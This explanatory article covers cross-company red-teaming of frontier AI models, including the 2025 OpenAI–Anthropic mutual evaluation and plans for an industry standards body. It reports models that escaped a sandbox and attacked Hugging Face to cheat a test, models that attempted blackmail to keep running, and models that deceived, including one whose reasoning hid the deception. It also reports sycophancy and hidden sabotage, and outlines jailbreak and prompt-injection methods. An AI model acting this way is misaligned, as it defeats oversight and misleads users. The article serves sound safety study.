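# Red-Teaming Across AI Companies: How Frontier Developers' Safety Systems Could Be Tested by Rivals and Shared Outside Teams

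## What cross-company red-teaming is and why it has been proposed

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before someone else exploits them. The practice began in military war games and spread to computer security, then to AI. Companies that build large AI models now routinely red-team their own products. Staff and hired specialists try to get a model to do things it should refuse, and engineers try to fix the faults they find. In cross-company red-teaming, staff at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, might test the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT while OpenAI's staff tested Claude's. Alternatively, a single team belonging to neither company might test both chatbots, along with Google DeepMind's Gemini and other companies' models.

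OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). But a developer that hires its own testers also decides who they are and what they examine. Proposals for cross-company red-teaming would take at least some of that control away from the developer.

The standard definition of red-teaming has narrowed a little over the years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used similar wording but covered only flaws in "an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises this narrowing, arguing that AI companies test finished models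 for technical faults, whereas the original exercise also questioned the design and the people in charge, ideally before anyone had built anything. A rival could test a company in either way, by attacking its chatbot or by checking whether the company would notice the attack and what it would do next.

### What a safety system consists of

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm, for example by helping someone make a disease more contagious. A safety system is all the safeguards around one model, plus the people and procedures that run them.

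Someone seeking dangerous help from a chatbot first needs an account. The company may require only an email address and a payment card, or it may want proof of identity for its riskier services, and it can turn away people it has banned before. The request then goes through an input filter, usually a separate model called a classifier, which blocks inputs that look dangerous. If the request passes, the chatbot will probably decline it, because it was trained to decline many requests of this sort. An input that gets around the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for nearly all forbidden requests. If a jailbreak defeats the trained refusal, the chatbot starts to answer, but an output filter, also a classifier, checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. If that fails too, software and staff later search the company's logs for suspicious accounts,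 and can close an account or alert the authorities.

Not every developer runs all of these layers. Those that do count on the layers failing in different ways, since a filter may judge a single exchange while the later review can look at a month of them. This makes test results harder to interpret. If the company has promised not to ban a tester's account, the tester has in effect skipped both the account checks and the later review, so a "break" in the test might soon have been stopped in real use.

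Agents, which browse the web and take actions on a user's behalf, disrupt the sequence. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or forum post that the agent will come across while working. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, has become a major worry for the companies. Checking accounts does not help because the account holder has done nothing wrong, and the harm may come from what the agent does rather than what it writes. Developers therefore also need to monitor their agents' actions.

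These safeguards apply to the public product, and companies may have far fewer of them internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A rival who tests only the public product would not detect this gap.

### What a test can measure

Testers can measure what a model is able to do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others, and people often confuse the three.

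Ability is best measured with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Testing a model's tendencies doesn't require an attacker. The tester sets up a situation, such as a task the model cannot finish honestly, and counts how often it cheats. Safeguards are tested by attacking them, and the natural measure is how much effort the attack takes. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that runs red-teaming contests, launched its first one in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that some models gave way within minutes, often open-source ones from Chinese developers, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but usually fell within about a day. Those times are far more useful to a company deciding what to fix than the fact that every model was jailbroken. Developers have since made their models much more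 robust.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much these measurements can differ. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Nobody had jailbroken them, and OpenAI was already testing their hacking ability. The failures were the models' tendency to cheat and a sandbox that didn't contain them. A contest to find jailbreaks in the public product would probably have found neither.

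### Four forms of the proposal

**Two companies swap tests.** Each gives the other access to its models, runs its existing tests on the other's models, and reports back. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. The arrangement is attractive because the testers have built the same kind of model themselves and already have working tools. One drawback is that six developers who all wanted to test one another would need 15 separate agreements and 30 rounds of testing, with no guarantee that any two rounds measured the same thing.

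**One outside body tests everyone.** This could be a government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates frontier models in the US, or an organisation that the industry sets up and funds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his plan to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and says it would begin with voluntary reviews before release. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a similar body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous, includes a version of its scheme in which a single auditor evaluates several developers' models. Using a single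 body makes results comparable, but any problem it overlooks is missed across the whole industry. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a competitive variant in which governments license several independent red-teaming firms and every frontier developer must hire one.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed in 2020 that companies pool their red teams in a community of professionals from different organisations, working on a well-defined part of AI that several of those organisations share. Members would see attacks that recur across companies and could warn firms that had not joined. Smaller developers would get better testing than they could afford alone. The report leaves open how wide the group's remit should be and how it would handle trade secrets. It also warns that pooling could backfire if everybody learns to test in the same way, because they would miss the same faults and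 feel safer than before.

**Strangers compete in an open contest.** Gray Swan's is the best-known current example. Its October 2026 round offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI, and its chat channel has about 15,000 members. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne whom no company would have thought to recruit. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports Anthropic's view that such events give more breadth than depth. They may also be getting harder to find participants for. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack agents, because it takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it.

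Real arrangements don't fit neatly into these categories. Gray Swan's public contest uses only models with their safeguards on, but the company also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and the safeguards are sometimes off.

### How the idea developed

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, all then at OpenAI, set out the reasoning before ChatGPT existed, in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (July 2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer to release only well-tested systems, but each fears that a less careful competitor will get to market first, so all of them test too little. By cooperation they meant that companies would take proper precautions while still competing, and a company is more likely to do this when it is confident that its competitors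 are doing the same. One of their four strategies was to open individual AI systems to greater scrutiny, provided that security and intellectual property concerns were addressed. They did not say that rivals should provide this scrutiny. Brundage's 2020 report came closer by proposing a shared community of red-teamers, and noted that developers had already discussed the risks of one another's language models in 2019.

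By 2023 the idea was specific enough to include in a survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do to 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of the experts replied. Of those, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should do red-teaming, and the same share backed third-party audits. Neither figure measures support for cross-company testing, because scrutiny by other labs was a separate item and an expert could easily want an independent auditor but not a competitor. The researchers also chose whom to survey, and a little under half of those experts did not reply.

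In August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their exchange, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba openly called for rivals to test each other. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he argued that AI had reached a "consequential" stage, with millions of people using it every day, and that the industry had to work out how to set a common standard despite the money at stake and the competition for staff.

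The tone changed after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for slowing AI development. The plan started with embedded evaluators, outside testers with access close to an employee's, and then called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* described the essay as a call to coordinate on testing and auditing, and reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint body before the essay was published. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before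 acting on safety. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement to test each other. By November Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one of five principles for a law.

### The argument for testing across companies

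Cross-company red-teaming has been proposed because a company's own testers share its assumptions. People who helped decide what a model should refuse will tend to test the refusals they thought of. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that people who did not build a system "may be able to more easily adopt" an attacker's approach to it, though in 2020 this was little more than a plausible guess. This argument supports using outsiders of any kind. The reason to include rivals in particular is that few other people have trained a frontier model and seen where the training goes wrong.

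Another argument for cross-company red-teaming is that a flaw in one company's model often exists in the others. This is plausible because developers train similar kinds of model on overlapping data with similar methods, and the record so far is consistent with it. Contestants in Gray Swan's first competition found jailbreaks for the models of every company involved. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their own AI systems. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". If companies' models do share flaws, a flaw that one team finds is useful to all of them, and keeping it private loses most of that benefit.

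These two steps are in tension, though. If the companies are so alike that their models share flaws, their testers may well share blind spots, and a rival's tester would then add little. The argument works only if the models are similar enough for findings about one to apply to another, and the testers are different enough to find what a company's own team missed. There is some reason to think both conditions hold. According to Lazzaro, Anthropic complained in 2024 that developers had no standard way of red-teaming, which made their results hard to compare. That lack of a standard is an advantage when companies test each other's models, at least until they all adopt the same one.

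Finally, one weak developer can cause harm that affects everyone. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and suffered the attack anyway. Competitors also suffer if the public or a government decides after a disaster that the whole industry is unsafe. The 2019 OpenAI post calls this a shared downside and cites nuclear power as the precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American plant operators created and funded INPO, a private regulator that inspects plants and shares its evaluations within the industry. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to want its competitors' safeguards to work.

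It is less clear that testing would reach the developer with the weakest safeguards, where it matters most. Someone refused by one chatbot can try others, and will presumably end up using the weakest. The companies that have discussed testing each other are the ones whose models took contestants hours to break in 2024, and nobody has explained how a voluntary scheme would bring in the companies whose models took minutes. Warning firms outside the group, as the 2020 report suggested, would help a bit.

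### The doubt about rivals as testers

Rivals have reasons to find too much, too little or the wrong things.

Rival testers might find too much because an embarrassing report about a competitor is good for business. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for what could be record stock market flotations, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year. Testers might also find too little, because a team that writes a harsh report can expect one in return, and both companies lose if customers conclude that no chatbot is safe. That shared risk gives companies a reason to test one another, but also a reason to keep quiet about the results. INPO, the model for cross-company red-teaming, shares its evaluations within the industry but not with the public.

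Even testers acting in good faith can focus on the wrong problems, because they use their existing tools, which are designed to detect the problems their own company has already worried about. A less scrupulous team could use its access to study how the other company's model works.

Leniency looks like the most serious of these. If a tester exaggerates a finding, the company under test has a strong incentive to rerun the test and rebut it. But if a tester doesn't report a fault, others can't tell whether the tester missed it or chose to leave it out, and nobody involved has much reason to check. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the broader question of whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his own company was winning.

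Giving the testing to an organisation with no product to sell reduces conflicts of interest, but it doesn't ensure that the testing is safe. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system. The independent company testing the model had caused the incident through a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

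## The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange is the only published case of two frontier developers testing each other's models. The companies ran the tests in June and early July and released their reports together on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) covered the Claude models in a post subtitled *OpenAI Safety Tests*. Anthropic covered OpenAI's models in a companion post, summarized in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

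Both companies have long since replaced the models tested, so the scores don't apply to today's chatbots. They are still the only direct evidence on whether a rival's testers find problems that a company has missed.

### How the companies ran the tests

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer straight away, and o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out their working before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way, and left reasoning on in most tests. It also ran the same tests on its own four models for comparison. All six models were already publicly available.

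Each company reached the other's models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters, because these would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI called this common practice in tests of dangerous abilities, but did not say which safeguards it or Anthropic had relaxed.

OpenAI used tests it already had and changed them as little as possible. The tests covered obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, resisting jailbreaks, making up facts, and scheming, which here means deceiving people or sabotaging work in pursuit of a goal. Software graded many of the answers, and staff also read a large selection of the apparent failures on the jailbreak test.

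Anthropic used its own model, Claude, for more of the work. Agents built on Claude held thousands of long, simulated conversations with the models under test, mostly in unusual situations. A separate investigator agent looked for problems without a fixed script, investigating each model 50 times for about 100 turns each. Anthropic's researchers also wrote some fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do something harmful on its own initiative. They then relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results.

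### What OpenAI found in Claude

A business that builds on a chatbot gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which are supposed to outrank anything a user types. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to extract it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models.

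The Claude models also did best when a simulated user pressed them over several turns to break the system prompt's rules, but that result is weaker than it looks because human red-teamers had found those conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude and acknowledged that nobody had searched for conversations that would work on Claude.

The transcripts were more informative than the scores. In one, Opus 4 recognized an attack, reasoned that it should return an empty reply, and then printed the password anyway. In another test, the system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and a simulated user described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped writing in verse and gave medical advice. This was a failure under the test's scoring rules, but OpenAI sensibly counted it as a success.

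To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT, a published benchmark. It took 60 questions in areas its policies prohibit and altered each in roughly 20 ways, for about 1,200 attempts per model. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each answer. The headline figure averages only the worst tenth of the attempts, so a model that fully complied with one attempt in ten and refused the rest would score zero. The reasoning models from both companies did well on this measure, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.

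Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader tended to misjudge refusals that redirected the user instead of flatly saying no, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. The Claude models did have a real weakness to one simple kind of rewording, which got past them more often than it got past o3. However, some other attacks failed only because Claude did not understand the text.

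Engineers presumably tune a grader mostly on their own models' answers, so it is likely to misjudge a rival's, and someone has to read the transcripts to catch the errors. OpenAI had a commercial reason to leave its first figure unqualified, but it explained the figure in a way that favoured Anthropic.

A second jailbreak test cast each model as a maths tutor who must guide a student without revealing the answer, even when the student argues for it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off was one of the two best performers and beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin, which was surprising because reasoning had generally helped. OpenAI's models also accept instructions in a separate developer message, which Claude lacked. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left the message out of the main comparison to be fair to Claude, so the comparison excluded a protection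 available to OpenAI's customers.

The companies' models differed most in how they handled questions they might get wrong. OpenAI ran two tests with web search turned off. One asked about real people and checked the answers against the public database Wikidata, and the other asked short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA. The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, and so made few false statements. In the test about people, o3 declined far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. The older GPT-4o performed best on that test.

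OpenAI took Claude's refusals as a sign that the models were aware of their own uncertainty, but its SimpleQA results make this less clear. The Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as o3, which tried to answer nearly everything. If they could have answered as many questions correctly as o3 and had declined the ones they were likely to miss, their ratio should have been better. So either they could answer fewer questions correctly or they were poor at choosing which ones to decline. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and got only a quarter of the rest right. SimpleQA also uses questions selected for being hard for ChatGPT, which should if anything have helped Claude in the comparison.

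OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 situations it had designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Each has a model work as an agent and gives it a reason to mislead someone. In one, the model can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. In another, it is given an impossible programming task and can either admit that it is impossible or claim to have finished. OpenAI ran every situation 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates.

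Those averages were below 25% for all the models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. A model that schemed every time in only three of the thirteen situations would average 23%, and so would one that schemed in about a quarter of the runs in every situation. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model never schemed. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did poorly. There was almost no difference between the companies, even though OpenAI had developed most of the situations to catch its own smaller models.

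The models' written reasoning differed in a way that the rates did not show. When o3 was about to deceive, its reasoning was usually explicit about it. Opus 4's reasoning tended to avoid words associated with lying, even in runs where the model went on to mislead. This makes deception harder to catch by reading Claude's reasoning, and a rival is well placed to notice the problem because it has a different model to compare against. In some runs, the reasoning also included remarks that the situation was probably a test, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

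### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to assist with misuse than o3 or either Claude model. Anthropic's simulated users asked for help making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, and the three models often complied after little more than a direct request. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than expected.

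The most interesting result is for o4-mini, which was among the most resistant models in OpenAI's jailbreak test but among the least resistant in Anthropic's misuse test. The results probably differ because the tests did. OpenAI disguised single forbidden questions, while Anthropic's agents held long conversations and could first give the model a permissive system prompt, as a careless business might. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought that o4-mini refused harmful requests reliably. This is the strongest evidence in the exchange that a company's own tests have blind spots, though OpenAI may well have had other tests that caught the same problem.

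Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. All the models showed some. In the worst cases, the model at first pushed back against a simulated user's paranoid or delusional beliefs, then endorsed them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

In the hand-built scenarios, every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Every model also occasionally blew the whistle when it found large-scale crime in an organisation that had given it broad freedom to act. Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others.

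Another test, SHADE-Arena, measured how well a model could carry out hidden sabotage alongside its ordinary work. Unlike the blackmail scenarios, it mostly tests ability rather than inclination. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to Claude models being better agents in general, and when it allowed for that, o4-mini looked relatively effective.

The models rarely refused harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 did so most often, in about 4% of some extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

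Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. It was "not acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control from any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. Claude did much of the scoring, which could have biased the results towards Claude, but any such bias was evidently not strong enough to put Opus 4 ahead of o3.

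*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* lists two other limitations of the set-up that may have hurt OpenAI's models. Anthropic connected the models to their simulated tools through plain text instead of the method OpenAI recommended, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required the tester to write the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

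Neither company used the exchange to disparage its competitor, and each published results in which the other's models beat its own. It is harder to tell whether they went easy on each other. Both knew that the results would come out on the same day, and neither reported anything that would have forced the other to withdraw a product, though there may have been nothing that serious to find.

### What the companies already knew

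OpenAI responded to most of Anthropic's findings by saying that it already knew about the problems and was working on them. This is plainly true of sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts how an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 led the chatbot to endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update and published a long account of what had gone wrong, which the software developer Simon Willison compared to a good engineering post-mortem. All this happened before the exchange began. Afterwards, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic and released its first public sycophancy tests.

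On misuse, OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results were broadly consistent with its own efforts to reduce forbidden content, and credited a new training method, Safe Completions, with part of GPT-5's improvement. It had already reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were vulnerable to jailbreaks. It said that reducing made-up facts remained a priority and that GPT-5 produced fewer of them. It was already studying deception with Apollo Research.

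The exchange does not deserve the credit for GPT-5. Testing ended in early July and OpenAI launched the model in early August, when most of its training was presumably over.

Less is known about the effect on Anthropic. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to how often Claude declined factual questions, but did not say whether Anthropic already knew about this or about the rewording that got past Claude's refusals. The blackmail result can't have surprised Anthropic much. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the same behaviour was reported in 2025 in models from across the industry, including Claude. Sycophancy persisted. In May 2026 Willison quoted new figures from Anthropic on people who ask Claude for personal guidance, which showed that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of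 those about relationships. These figures use a different measure, so they don't show whether Claude had improved since Opus 4.

OpenAI did not name any flaw that it had first learned of from Anthropic, though a company has an obvious reason to say that it already knew, and knowing that a kind of problem exists is different from knowing how bad it is. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests confirmed some of its internal results and covered unusual subjects, such as spiritual conversations and whistleblowing, that its own tests had not prioritized. Confirmation from a competitor has some value, but it is probably not what most people have in mind when they call for rivals to red-team each other.

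### A comparison of models more than a test of safeguards

The exchange mostly did not test either company's safety system. Both companies deliberately relaxed some outer safeguards, and neither tested whether an account could get past the other's identity checks or whether staff would notice a suspicious user. GPT-4o's trained refusals failed when it gave dangerous help in Anthropic's tests, but an ordinary ChatGPT user might not have received the same answer. Likewise, o3's good results don't measure how well the filters around it work.

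Parts of the exchange were red-teaming in a narrower sense. The jailbreak tests attacked the models' trained refusals, and Anthropic's investigator agent could adapt its approach. But OpenAI mostly replayed fixed attacks, many of which its staff had developed against other models. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so replayed attacks can't measure how long a determined person would need to jailbreak Claude.

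OpenAI wrote that it wanted to explore what the models might attempt, not to estimate how likely harm was in real use, and warned against sweeping conclusions. The scenarios were deliberately artificial. A model that resorts to blackmail in a story written to invite it may never meet those conditions in real use, and nobody knows how to convert the rate of such behaviour in tests into a rate in real use. The exchange is probably best described as each company running its behavioural tests on the other's models, with a little red-teaming of trained refusals.

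The companies could have done much of this without an agreement, since both sell access to their models. The agreement added permission, relaxed safeguards and a commitment to publish. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, have since described new failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic also released its evaluation materials from the exchange so that people outside such partnerships could run the tests.

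Another drawback of testing released models is that the findings arrive too late to delay a launch. Every model in the exchange was in public use before the rival's testers started.

OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models were fairly easy to test, and that shared tools and standards would make another round even easier. It added that government testing institutes and similar independent bodies were particularly useful for supplying them. Since OpenAI had just tested a rival's models itself, this suggests fairly strongly that pairs of companies testing each other's models would not be enough.

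### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude at the end of July 2025, after the two companies had tested each other's models but before they published their reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's report, in which Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

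OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to cut off access was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models*. Crouse (2025) writes in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said the access served benchmarking and safety improvements. The two companies' descriptions don't really contradict each other, because a developer that measures its unfinished model against a rival's is both testing the model and building a competitor.

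TechCrunch reports that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That promise left Anthropic to decide what counted as a safety evaluation. Because a rival's testers work for a company building a competing product, a longer arrangement would need written terms that separate testing from product development.

### The agreement of 2026

The two companies later tried to write such terms, in the near-deal that The Information reported in September 2026. Their talks came before the year's run of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item based on that report, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would run a series of tests on the other's models for vulnerabilities or potential dangers. Each would get API access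 to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and both agreed not to keep the other's data from the tests.

The agreement was nominally closer to red-teaming than the 2025 exchange because its stated purpose was to find vulnerabilities. But the access was much the same, so a rival's warning would still have come after the model's public release. The agreement probably would not have covered the failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, because that failure began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

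The Chinese headline describes the talks as still under way, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that they had ended. His source is a podcast, *The AI Daily Brief*, which summarised the coverage. In that version, the companies reached the formal contracting stage but abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". It is also unknown which company withdrew, and when. These accounts do not establish whether the companies would have relaxed their filters for the tests or published the results.

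Ehsan offers his own explanations for the collapse. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. A written warning from a rival could also count heavily against a company in court if it kept selling the model. Distillation is the less convincing explanation because, under the reported terms, testers would have used models that any customer could already query and would have promised not to keep the data. The legal risk is more plausible, but there is no evidence that it caused the collapse.

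The idea gained supporters after the deal failed. Ehsan reports that Elon Musk made a similar proposal at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

OpenAI and Anthropic were still talking in September, now with Google as well. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The timing suggests this work was separate from the abandoned deal, which OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed before the July incident. Any cooperation had also become legally riskier. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that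 they had agreed to slow AI development. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a signed testing agreement or a second exchange.

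## Choosing who runs the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic ran one exchange and then failed to sign an agreement for another. If two willing companies can't arrange regular testing between themselves, someone else may have to organise it. Besides a rival, an industry-owned body could run the tests, as could a government institute such as UK AISI or CAISI (the testing centre in the US Commerce Department), a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a contractor that the developer pays.

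The table rates each option as of early December 2026. The row for an industry body is partly guesswork, because nobody has yet launched one that tests models.

| Organiser | Skill | Independence | Security clearance | Funding | Power to compel access | Trust from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Very high, since it trains frontier models itself | Low | Some staff, through government contracts | Its own budget | None | Low |
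| Industry body | High if it can match industry pay | Low to moderate, depending on who governs it | Hard to get without a government sponsor | Member companies | Only what members agree to | Low outside the founding companies |
| Government institute | High, despite lower pay | High from companies, lower from politicians | Yes | Taxes | None in US or UK law, though the US government can apply pressure | Fairly high at home, less abroad |
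| Nonprofit evaluator | High in a few areas | Fairly high, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Rare | Mostly donations | None | High among safety researchers, mixed elsewhere |
| Paid contractor | Varies a lot | Low, because the client can hire someone else | Some firms | Fees from the developer | None beyond its contract | Low to moderate |

All five options are weak on access because testers can usually test only what a developer chooses to show them. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand access to a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act.

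Rivals are the strongest candidates on skill, but their advantage is no longer overwhelming, because teams that don't sell AI models can also do this work well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and recruits strong technical staff on lower salaries.

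Security clearances limit who can run some of the most important tests. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen or a warhead is dangerous, a tester has to know which details would really help, and governments classify much of that information. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that this makes state-backed evaluators unusually well placed to assess national security risks. In the US, a person needs a government agency, or a firm that already does classified work for one, to sponsor their clearance. Without clearances, rivals and nonprofits can still test how a model behaves, but they are poorly placed to judge how close it comes to enabling a weapon.

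### The plan for an industry body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the US lead the creation of a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, according to a Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wrote that its funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to hire top researchers and pay for large amounts of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

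FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. One advantage it has is that federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join, so a broker can escape its rules only by leaving the business. Another is that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves those rules and hears appeals.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted something similar for AI, with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 gives a fuller, compatible account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributing the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. 李 adds that the White House then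 told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, and hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

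As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model is released and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for the growing range of tests that frontier models need, and wanted additional testing beyond CAISI's. It was still unclear how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work and whether they would duplicate each other's tests.

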